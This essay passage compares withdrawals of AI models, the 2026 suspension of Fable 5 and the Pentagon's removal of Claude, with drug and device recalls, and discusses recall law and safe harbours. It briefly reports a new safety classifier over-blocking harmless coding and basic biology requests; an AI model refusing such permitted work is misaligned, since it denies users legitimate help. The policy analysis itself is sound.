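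Others questioned how the government had reached its decision. On 18 June, members of Congress asked the department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process they believed the law required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog described the result as a secret letter that effectively withdrew a technology worldwide. It also noted that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

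By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing his department's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

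When the pause ended, users got a more restricted product. The new classifier also stops more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Opus 4.8. Within days, some users were complaining about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to loosen the restrictions as it got better at distinguishing misuse from ordinary work.

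### What the customers lost

The best measurement of the shutdown's effects comes from a study of software developers. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 people who had used Fable 5 for public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers there propose changes to a project in "pull requests", and someone "merges" the ones they accept. Claude's coding tool can add the model's name to each request, so Hua could see what people switched to.

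Developers switched models almost at once when Fable 5 was suspended. Of their pull requests that named a Claude model, 82.3% named Fable 5 in the three days when it was first available. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability.

Hua then compared the group with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone on the same day, such as a weekend. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The interval includes zero, so losing the stronger model may have made no difference. The developers who had used Fable 5 opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2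 after it.

That effect is small partly because people used Fable 5 for only about half of the work Hua could identify, averaged over the periods before and after the suspension. For a pull request written with the model, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, though this could also be due to chance.

The merge rate also had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so no model could have raised the share by more than about seven points. In a sample Hua checked, developers had merged 95% of the requests themselves, which shows that they were satisfied with the code but not that it was good. If Opus 4.8 made them work longer on each change, or produced code that will cause trouble later, the merge rate would not show it.

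Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model can already do. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the disruption from withdrawing a model depends much more on whether the fallback can do the same job than on which model scores higher in tests. Hua also cites a study that found no change in experienced developers' overall output on GitHub when Italy banned ChatGPT, even though they lost the tool entirely.

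The main reason not to generalise from the withdrawal of Fable 5 is that the model had been out for only three days. Nobody had let staff go because of it or forgotten how to work without it, and the model most customers had probably been using the week before was still available.

Companies that had built the model into their own software may have had more trouble, particularly if their systems automatically adopted the newest version. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find every program that might use the suspended models, including through other suppliers. The law firm also warned them not to assume they could send the same work straight to Opus 4.8, since their policies, promises to their own customers or industry rules might require them to validate that model first.

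The law firm also told customers to record when their access ended and what they used instead. Those records would help in a contract dispute. An American customer could argue that the order covered only foreigners, so Anthropic chose to cut off everyone else. Anthropic could reply that it had no lawful way to serve some users without risking access by others, and that the government had given it no time to build one. As with federal contracts, a government order is a much better excuse for stopping than a developer's own decision, but it may not excuse a shutdown that goes further than the order required.

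### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon was already using Claude in its work when its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons came to a head. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The military used it to sift intelligence reports, including during the war with Iran.

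On 27 February 2026 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks, Scientific American reported.

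In a memo of 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. She wrote that enemies could exploit vulnerabilities, posing "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to stop using the products on defence work by the same deadline.

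Davies also allowed exemptions, which only she could grant. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes her as reserving them for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". An office had to show that the work was critical to a national security operation, that no viable alternative existed, and that it had a plan to reduce the risk.

In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 2 April Davies issued an almost identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The new memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

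Each level of the military also needed time to write its own instructions. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) found that the Air Force did not issue its order until 21 May, although the order was less than a page long. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July, telling them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September. Even reporting their use could be difficult, because a company that buys software from several suppliers may not know which of its programs rely on Claude.

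Many of the people who had to carry out the orders did not want to. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, staff and contractors described Claude as better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the change. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle their dispute before the deadline. Some who complied went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel.

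They also had practical reasons for delay. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained instructions and automated tasks that its engineers had built with Claude's coding tool. Palantir had to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

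The Pentagon moved faster than that. On 31 August it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform for unclassified work that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

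*Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had completely stopped using Claude by 5 October, ten days after its appeals court victory over Anthropic.

Michael's account needs some caution because he had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and so had a reason to present the move as easy. He said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he gave no measurements. His 90% could refer to systems, users or tasks, and the last 10% may well have been the hardest.

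Removing a model also does not mean that its replacement works as well. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. That gap had other causes, since the official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an email inbox. Saunders was talking about certifying replacements, whereas offices can meet a deadline for removing Claude by doing some tasks manually or not at all. The Pentagon may also have shortened its usual checks. His forecast overestimated how long it would take to stop using Claude, but it could still be right about how long full replacement takes.

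### Why one took hours and the other took months

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | 3 days | About 7 months after the contract |
| Notice | None | 6 months, later extended |
| Who turned it off | Anthropic, for all customers at once | Each office and contractor |
| Time until use ended | About a day | About 7 months |
| Main substitutes | Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
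| Exceptions | Over 100 US organisations, after two weeks | Critical work with no alternative |
| Result | Back after 19 days | Gone by early October |

The withdrawals of Fable 5 and of Claude at the Pentagon differed most clearly in who had to act. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on servers it controlled or could have others shut off, so it could end everyone's access without asking users, who could complain but not delay the withdrawal. At the Pentagon, thousands of people had to find Claude in their own systems and remove it, and each could delay a little.

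The hope of a reversal made waiting more attractive, because anyone who rebuilt a system in April might have had to rebuild it again in June if Anthropic won in court or made a deal. Some contractors therefore looked for ways to remove Claude that would let them restore it quickly. Hospital staff might do the same after a disputed safety warning, particularly if the developer promised a fix within weeks.

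Fable 5 users could switch to another model from the same supplier and keep using the same tools. The Pentagon's alternatives came from other companies, needed approval for classified networks, and did not automatically work with software built around Claude. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If several models had already been approved, the department could have moved the simpler work to another one in weeks.

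A substitute that does well in tests may still not satisfy users. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to its warmer manner, and OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Fable 5 users, by contrast, accepted a lower-scoring model with no measurable loss of output. Programmers mostly want code that works, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may not see any other model as a replacement.

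Not all of Fable 5's users returned to it right away. Of the group's pull requests that named a model in the two weeks after it returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5. The new limits may have put people off, or they may have found Opus 4.8 good enough. This is good news for anyone worried about lock-in, but less so for a developer deciding whether to pause a model voluntarily. Many of these users simply switched to another Anthropic model. A developer with no other model to offer could lose its users to a competitor for good, so it has a stronger reason to leave a doubtful model running.

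### If the model had really been unsafe

Neither case followed an agreed finding that the model was unsafe. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was, and the Pentagon turned against Claude after a dispute over contract terms. Users in both cases also had other models available.

The Pentagon would probably have removed Claude faster if people had agreed that the model was faulty. Staff resisted the order partly because they thought it was pointless, and one IT contractor said that career specialists considered it "stupid". They might have felt differently if an audit had found that Claude was misidentifying targets. Their resistance is therefore weak evidence that people would try to keep using a model they knew to be dangerous.

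The Pentagon's delay is hard to interpret for the same reason. In March the Pentagon described Claude as a potentially catastrophic risk, but it kept using Claude in a war for months. Perhaps it depended on Claude so heavily that it had to accept the risk, which would be alarming for anyone who hopes to withdraw a faulty model quickly. Or perhaps its leaders never thought the risk was that serious, which would fit with the softer memo in April. In that case, the delay would be very weak evidence about how quickly a faulty model could be withdrawn.

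Substitutes might be worse in a real emergency than they were in these cases. Fable 5's users moved mostly to another Anthropic model, which could have shared a fault with it. The Pentagon moved to other companies' products, but those companies had to take on only one large new customer, not every business that used Claude.

Speed also matters more when a fault is hurting people. In the chest-scan example, using the model on patients with scarred lungs causes 18 extra missed cancers a year. A phase-out as long as the Pentagon's would mean about ten more. Immediately restricting the model to patients with clear lungs would avoid that. The Pentagon's exemptions, by contrast, allowed the longest use of Claude in the most critical operations, where it was hardest to stop using but where a faulty model could also do the most damage.

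## What do drug and device withdrawals show?

Drug and device makers have often had to act on findings that a product was hurting people, unlike Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. Some stopped selling the product within weeks, while others fought withdrawal for years. A lot depended on what patients could use instead.

### Vioxx: plenty of other painkillers

Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx (rofecoxib) worldwide on 30 September 2004. The FDA had not required the withdrawal, according to its *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004). The agency announced at the time that the board overseeing a long-term trial had recommended stopping the trial because patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on a placebo.

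About 2 million people were taking Vioxx, and more than 84 million had taken it at some point, according to Merck's figures in a report by NPR (2004). Most could switch to another drug, since Vioxx belongs to the same broad family as ibuprofen and naproxen. The Malta Medicines Authority told patients to arrange another treatment with their doctor at their earliest convenience. It also had to say whether the substitutes shared the problem, and advised that the new evidence did not extend to four closely related drugs. If an AI model were withdrawn, hospitals would likewise need to know whether a rival model of similar design had the same fault.

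Vioxx was withdrawn quickly once the trial result was in, but by then it had been on sale for more than five years. The Maltese regulator put the added risk at about 3 clot-related events for every 400 patient-years of treatment, and the difference showed up only after 18 months. A doctor with 40 patients on Vioxx would have seen roughly one extra event every three years, which nobody would notice, so it took a comparison group to reveal the risk. If all 2 million users had run the same risk as the trial's participants, there would have been about 15,000 extra events a year.

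### Makena: a maker that refused

The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, a faster route for drugs with promising early evidence, which requires the maker to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The first trial had found fewer premature births but had not shown that the babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial, with nearly four times as many women, found no significant effect on premature births or the babies' health.

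The company announced that result on 8 March 2019, according to Pharmacy Times. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic applications on 6 April 2023 (FDA, 2023).

Procedure took up most of those four years. In October 2019 an advisory committee voted nine to seven to pursue withdrawal (American Pharmaceutical Review, *AMAG Reports on FDA Advisory Committee Meeting for Makena*). According to Witten's (2023) *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it, while the two sides argued over documents and other preparations.

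Covis Pharma, which had acquired the drug by then, agreed that the second trial had not confirmed the benefit. But it gave several reasons to keep Makena on sale:

- The second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States.
- The drug might still help a higher-risk group, which Covis identified from 87 of the trial's participants.
- Some pharmacies would mix their own versions under looser manufacturing standards.
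- Minority women, who bear more of the burden of premature birth, would have no other option.
- A further trial would be easier to run if the drug stayed on sale.

The developer of a faulty model could make nearly all these arguments, and some might be correct. For example, the hospital's audit supports keeping the chest-scan model for patients with clear lungs. Covis's case for a narrower group was much weaker, because the company chose the group and a new way of measuring the benefit after seeing the results. One committee member warned that later studies often fail to confirm such findings.

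The committee that met in October 2022 voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. One member, Dr Ellenberg, said, "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." The patient representative said that if she were offered a place in a randomised trial while Makena was on the market, she would find a way to get the drug. The same problem slowed the breast cancer transplant trials. Another member, by contrast, expected women to hesitate to join a trial of a drug the FDA had withdrawn.

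Makena was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market, according to Fortune (2023). Earlier makers had all agreed to withdraw their drugs once the agency made its intention clear. So Makena's four-year delay may reflect how long a determined maker can hold out more than how long a withdrawal usually takes. It is also a poor guide to how quickly officials would act in an emergency. Makena had known side effects, including blood clots, but the main complaint was that it didn't work, and officials might have moved faster if it had been killing people.

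Professional guidance was slow to change too. After the 2019 vote, two American obstetric societies recommended no changes to their guidance, according to the maternal health centre CMIH (2019). In 2022 the nurses' association AWHONN reported that the obstetricians' guidance would stay in effect until the FDA decided. A doctor who had stopped prescribing Makena could still defend that choice, because CMIH advised doctors to decide with each patient whether to use it. A firmer guideline would have made the choice harder to defend. If a hospital's duty to use a model ends only when the endorsing body withdraws its endorsement, as Berz's account might suggest, the duty could continue for years after the evidence has stopped supporting the model.

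The FDA's decision left patients with no proven treatment to replace Makena. Shipping the drug between states became unlawful the same day, but the FDA acknowledged that some stock was already in circulation and told patients with questions to ask their healthcare provider.

### Tysabri: a pause that patients wanted to end

The FDA approved Tysabri (natalizumab) on 23 November 2004 to treat multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the protective coating of the nerves. Jones and Katz recount in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients* that within weeks of the approval, the drug's maker, Biogen Idec, reported the first cases of PML, a rare brain infection that usually kills or severely disables patients.

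Sales stopped on 28 February 2005, less than 14 weeks after approval, according to Psychiatric Times. Three patients had developed the infection, and two had died. The FDA also halted the drug's clinical trials.

Biogen used the pause to re-examine the people who had taken Tysabri in trials, and found no more cases. The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006 and held a public hearing the next month. BioWorld reported that nearly every patient or relative who spoke during three hours of public testimony pleaded for the drug's return. In the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006), Barbara Crooks, who had given up her job as a medical technician because of the disease, said she was willing to take a calculated risk. The family of Anita Smith, who died after 37 doses, said that her disease had been mild and that nobody had told them the drug could kill her.

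The committee voted unanimously for Tysabri's return. It is hard to tell how much the patients influenced the vote, because the medical case was already strong. Tysabri had cut relapses by 68% over two years, more than twice as much as the other main drugs. Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said at the hearing that it "unequivocally works" and that no alternative was seen as equally good.

People who travel to a hearing are also likely to want the drug more than most patients do. The National MS Society surveyed more than 800 patients beforehand, and BioWorld reported that they showed significant interest in the drug but were uncertain about using it. A hearing on a withdrawn AI model could be even more one-sided, because the model's users would know what they had lost, while a patient with scarred lungs might never learn that the model had missed their tumour.

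Tysabri returned under tight restrictions in June 2006, about 15 months after the suspension. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* limited it mainly to patients for whom other treatments had failed or were intolerable, and warned against combining it with other drugs that alter the immune system. Patients, prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres all had to register with the TOUCH programme. Patients needed a brain scan before starting, and doctors had to evaluate them at three months, at six months and every six months after that.

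TOUCH also had built-in enforcement. Before each monthly infusion, staff went through a checklist with the patient. If they found any warning sign, they withheld the infusion unless the prescriber specifically allowed it. If a centre didn't return the checklist, Biogen generally sent no more of the drug for that patient. The developer of a hosted model could easily do something similar, for instance by refusing to process a chest scan until the hospital confirmed that the patient's lungs were clear.

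Natalizumab turned out to be riskier than the committee had been told. The estimate in 2006 was 1 case of PML per 1,000 patients. A later review, *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab*, gives a figure of about 4 per 1,000. Longer treatment probably explains part of the increase, since the risk rises after two years of treatment.

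Because TOUCH tracked every American patient, it helped the FDA work out who was in most danger, including people who had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. It is less clear whether it prevented many infections, and Jones and Katz ended their presentation with the question "Does it really help?" *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the programme for not requiring doctors to report the result of a blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and notes that some never ordered the test.

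### When taking a product back can do more harm

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads are thin wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some fractured, which could make the defibrillator give needless shocks or fail to give a needed one. On 15 October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling the leads and told doctors to stop implanting them. About 268,000 had been implanted by then, 172,000 of them in the United States.

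Withdrawing the Sprint Fidelis lead was an easy decision for new patients, because surgeons could use a different lead. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007) reported that 97.7% of Sprint Fidelis leads were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1% of the company's Sprint Quattro leads. The difference wasn't statistically significant yet, but Medtronic expected it to become significant and withdrew the Fidelis lead without waiting.

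People who already had the leads had to weigh the risk of failure against the risk of removal. Published estimates of the chance that removal would cause a major complication, meaning death or further surgery, ranged from 1.4% to 7.3%. Sprint Fidelis had added about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a lead failing within 30 months, and Medtronic had identified five deaths in which a fracture might have played a part. Even on the lowest estimate, removal was about as likely to cause a major complication as the defect was to cause an extra failure, and many failures do much less harm than a major complication. At those rates, removing all 268,000 leads would have caused major complications in about 3,800 to 19,600 patients.

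Medtronic and its panel of independent doctors therefore advised against removing working leads, except in unusual cases. They recommended instead that doctors reprogram the defibrillators to sound an alert at signs of a fracture and to be less likely to give a needless shock. The FDA still classed the action as a recall and explained to patients that recalling an implant does not always mean taking it out.

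The advice seems to have been sound. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* cites a later study in which 8.1% of patients had major complications when surgeons extracted a Sprint Fidelis lead, and one patient died. The review also cautions that published results come mostly from leads that had been implanted for much less time than the recalled leads still in patients. If removal gets more dangerous with time, these patients were somewhat like a hospital whose radiologists are losing their skills.

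According to Public Citizen's *Letter Urging an Investigation of Medtronic Defibrillator Recall* (2007), the Minneapolis Heart Institute stopped implanting Medtronic's defibrillator leads in January 2007, and one of its doctors, Robert Hauser, contacted the company in early February. Medtronic wrote to doctors about the fractures in March but kept selling the leads until October. Public Citizen is an advocacy group and was pressing for an investigation, but it is hard to dispute its basic point that every lead implanted in those months went into someone who could not easily have it removed. When a product is hard to give up, there is a strong case for refusing new users early, even on evidence too weak to justify taking it from existing users. A developer with doubts about its chest-scan model could stop signing up new hospitals long before it switched the model off at existing ones.

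Philips's 2021 recall of breathing machines raised a similar difficulty, though without surgery. Foam inside the machines could break down, so patients had to weigh the danger of continuing therapy against the danger of stopping. Someone with mild sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, might manage for a few weeks without a machine, while someone who cannot breathe unaided has to keep using theirs until a replacement arrives. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as an example of how long recalls can take to begin. It also mentions a proposed remedy of giving each device a unique identifier so that the maker can trace it. To trace AI in the same way, a hospital would need a record of which model and version each department uses.

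### Recalls of medical AI

Regulators and manufacturers already recall medical devices that contain AI. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took the 950 such devices that the FDA had cleared and searched its recall database for each of them in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. (One problem that affected several devices counted several times.)

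Wrong diagnoses or measurements led to 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function led to another 44. Seventy-nine recalls came in the first year after clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the FDA's usual route. That route does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people, and devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. Hospitals could still have been using these devices, since a firm may leave a device running while it works on a correction.

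Lee and colleagues sorted the recalls by cause, not remedy, so their count does not separate removals from software fixes. Other studies give only indirect evidence. Chen and colleagues found that manufacturers blamed software design for 42% of 162 recalls of AI devices, compared with 7% of recalls of other devices cleared by the same route. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, attributed 85 of 113 recalls to software. A new version can often fix a software fault, so corrections are probably common, but a firm could also decide to withdraw a badly designed program instead of fixing it.

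Many of these recalls also had little to do with AI. Lin and colleagues list, for example, grease that left marks on head scans and a probe handle that might crack. One entry, a program whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis, does resemble the chest-scan fault. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone programs.

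Standalone programs may be safer, but developers can also fix them with ordinary updates, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they missed updates that nobody labelled as recalls. If the developer of the chest-scan model quietly corrected the fault, the fault might never appear in the statistics, and other hospitals might not know to recheck old scans.

### The cases side by side

| Product | From warning to action | Who decided | Alternatives | Existing users |
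|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | Soon after the trial board's advice, but 5 years after approval | Merck | Many other painkillers | Switched with their doctor's help |
| Makena | 4 years after the failed trial | FDA, against the maker's wishes | None proven | Some stock still in circulation |
| Tysabri | Under 14 weeks; back after about 15 months | Biogen, then the FDA on its return | Less effective drugs | Lost the drug, then could apply through TOUCH |
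| Sprint Fidelis | About 9 months after one hospital stopped using it | Medtronic | Another lead, but only for new patients | Mostly kept the lead, with new alert settings |
| Philips breathing machines | Slow to begin | Philips | A replacement machine, once available | Weighed stopping against continuing |

The availability of good substitutes does not fully explain how quickly drugs were withdrawn. Tysabri's makers suspended it faster than anyone withdrew Makena, even though Tysabri's patients had more to lose. Tysabri's danger was deadly, and the company agreed that it had to act. Alternatives mostly determined what happened next, including whether a drug came back and whether existing users had to give it up.

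### Where AI models differ from medicines

A developer that hosts its model can stop all use within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. When Merck withdrew a drug, it had to rely on 2 million people to stop taking their pills. However, a patient with pills left can see a doctor before they run out, but a hosted model stops for every hospital at once, including one with a single radiologist on the night shift. If the danger allows it, the developer can give users who have no fallback a few more days of access.

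Models that anyone can download are more like the Sprint Fidelis leads. But Medtronic could at least reach the doctors who had implanted its leads, and there were no new leads once it stopped making them. People can keep copying a downloaded model indefinitely. A public warning would still help with an accidental fault, since a hospital whose model misses tumours wants to know. It would do little against deliberate misuse, and might even tell criminals which model to look for.

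Failures of AI models are also more closely correlated than those of drugs. Vioxx caused an extra clot-related event in about 1 in 130 patients a year, at different times and places. A bad update can introduce the same error at every hospital on the same morning, and the rival models may share it. But uniformity is a large advantage in testing. If hospitals run identical copies in the same way, an audit at one is evidence about all the others, and researchers can test a stored copy on thousands of old scans in days. Merck's trial, by contrast, had to follow patients for more than 18 months before the danger showed.

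A developer can also repair a model, while Biogen could only change who received Tysabri and how closely doctors monitored those patients. A pause is therefore more useful for AI, because the model may return without the fault, if the repair has not made it worse at something else.

Finally, drugs and implants mostly endanger the people who use them. Barbara Crooks could accept the risk of a brain infection in exchange for walking better. If the danger is that someone will use a model to build a weapon, an agency deciding whether to bring the model back would need evidence from people other than those who use it.

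## Which shutdown and recall rules would keep withdrawal possible?

Drug and device law specifies in advance who can withdraw a product, on what evidence and after what hearing. Much of the equivalent law for AI models either has not taken effect or comes from another field.

### What governments can already order

The European Union has the fullest set of powers on paper. Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a developer that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable or recall it, and must inform deployers. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use. Legislators postponed both duties in 2026, and for the chest-scan model they would probably start in August 2028, the date for products such as medical devices. Until then, a European medical director must rely on device law and negligence law.

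Article 79 covers developers that don't act. A national authority that has good reason to think a system presents a risk must investigate. If the system breaks the Act, the authority gives the developer at most 15 working days to correct or withdraw it. If the developer misses the deadline, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country, and other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. The process is careful, but 15 working days is three weeks, a long time when a fault is already hurting people. In three weeks, the scarred-lung fault would cause about one extra missed cancer at one hospital, or about 100 across a hundred similar hospitals using the model.

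For general-purpose models, the Commission can request a withdrawal under Article 93. It can first talk to the developer and accept binding promises instead. A developer that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a fine doesn't itself take the model out of use, and a request can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

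In the United States, the FDA can order a device recall if it finds a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious injury or death. It first orders the maker to stop distribution and tell hospitals to stop using the device, then offers a hearing before requiring a recall. Under the statute, the agency can't take a device back from hospitals if removing it would endanger patients more than leaving it in place, which is much the same comparison the medical director has to make. The weaker the hospitals' fallback, therefore, the harder it is for the agency to remove a faulty device.

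Most AI models are not medical devices, and the United States has no general law for recalling them, so the government used export controls against Fable 5 in June. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argued that even if the decision was right, officials had improvised with powers not designed for AI and had given the company no due process. Export controls are also poorly suited to many faults. If Fable 5 had been misreading Americans' chest scans, restricting foreigners' access would not have helped.

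Since then the administration has set up what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system. It had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models the system covered.

State laws mostly give officials information. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) says that California requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Both states also make developers publish and follow a safety framework, but neither law gives officials a general power to switch a model off. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became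 law.

Bullock thought the best federal proposal so far was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, but opposed it as written because it would override too many state laws. The draft would have independent auditors judge whether developers were controlling catastrophic risks. But Bullock could not tell what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. The developer might face a penalty for not hiring an auditor, yet be free to ignore the auditor's advice.

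### Why an order protects more than a pause

If the developer of the chest-scan model switches it off on Monday because of its own tests, it is in a much worse legal position than if it keeps the model running until a regulator orders it off on Friday. Customers lose the same service either way.

Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted, excuses a seller that cannot deliver because it is complying in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. The seller must tell its customers promptly and, if it can still supply some of them, divide the available supply fairly. The section covers goods, and a hosted AI model may not qualify, but courts apply a similar principle to services. The excuse is weaker if the seller's own fault led to the order, and it fails if the contract put that risk on the seller.

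An informal government demand can sometimes excuse a company for missing a contract deadline. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered airliners late because officials pressed it to put military orders first during the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held that the maker could rely on its contract's excuse for government acts even though officials had issued no formal order. They had the power to issue one, so the request was hard to refuse.

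A developer that pauses a model without any such pressure has chosen to stop supplying it because of a fault, and no outsider has confirmed the danger. Its customers can say that it should have tested the model better. The hospital has a similar problem. If the law forbids it to use the model, a court won't find it negligent for obeying, although it can still be liable if it manages badly without the model. If the medical director alone decides to stop, the hospital also has to defend that decision.

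These rules reward waiting for an order over pausing voluntarily. One remedy would be to let a regulator confirm a voluntary pause within a few days, if the evidence supports it, and treat the pause as an order from the moment it began. But the regulator would need enough experts to judge the evidence that quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about a proposal for testing models before release. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate each model but could not block its release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time.

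### A safe harbour for stopping in good faith

A safe harbour could protect a hospital or developer that suspends a model before any official has acted. For a limited time, nobody could win damages from it merely because of the suspension, if it reasonably believed the model was dangerous and recorded its reasons.

American hospitals already have similar legal protection when they suspend a doctor. Under the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, a hospital that disciplines a doctor is generally immune from damages if it reasonably believed it was improving care, tried to learn the facts and gave the doctor a fair procedure. If someone's health is in imminent danger, the hospital can suspend the doctor immediately and hold the hearing later. It can also suspend a doctor for up to 14 days while it investigates, which is almost exactly what the medical director wants to do with the model.

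The immunity mainly protects hospitals from the doctors they suspend, but the medical director is worried about patients. Someone with clear lungs whose cancer goes unnoticed during the pause would lose a claim through no fault of their own. A 14-day limit would keep the number of such patients small, since two weeks of full withdrawal would lead to about two more missed cancers than a restriction would. A public fund could compensate those patients, as the United States compensates people injured by vaccines without making them prove negligence. Somebody would have to finance the fund, and deciding which cancers the model would have caught could be slow.

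The protection should cover only the decision to stop. Patients should still be able to sue the hospital for cutting its staff so far that any pause was bound to hurt people, or for not telling referring doctors that the model was off. The developer should remain liable for the fault that made the pause necessary. Otherwise it could avoid liability for releasing a poorly tested model by withdrawing it after the first injuries.

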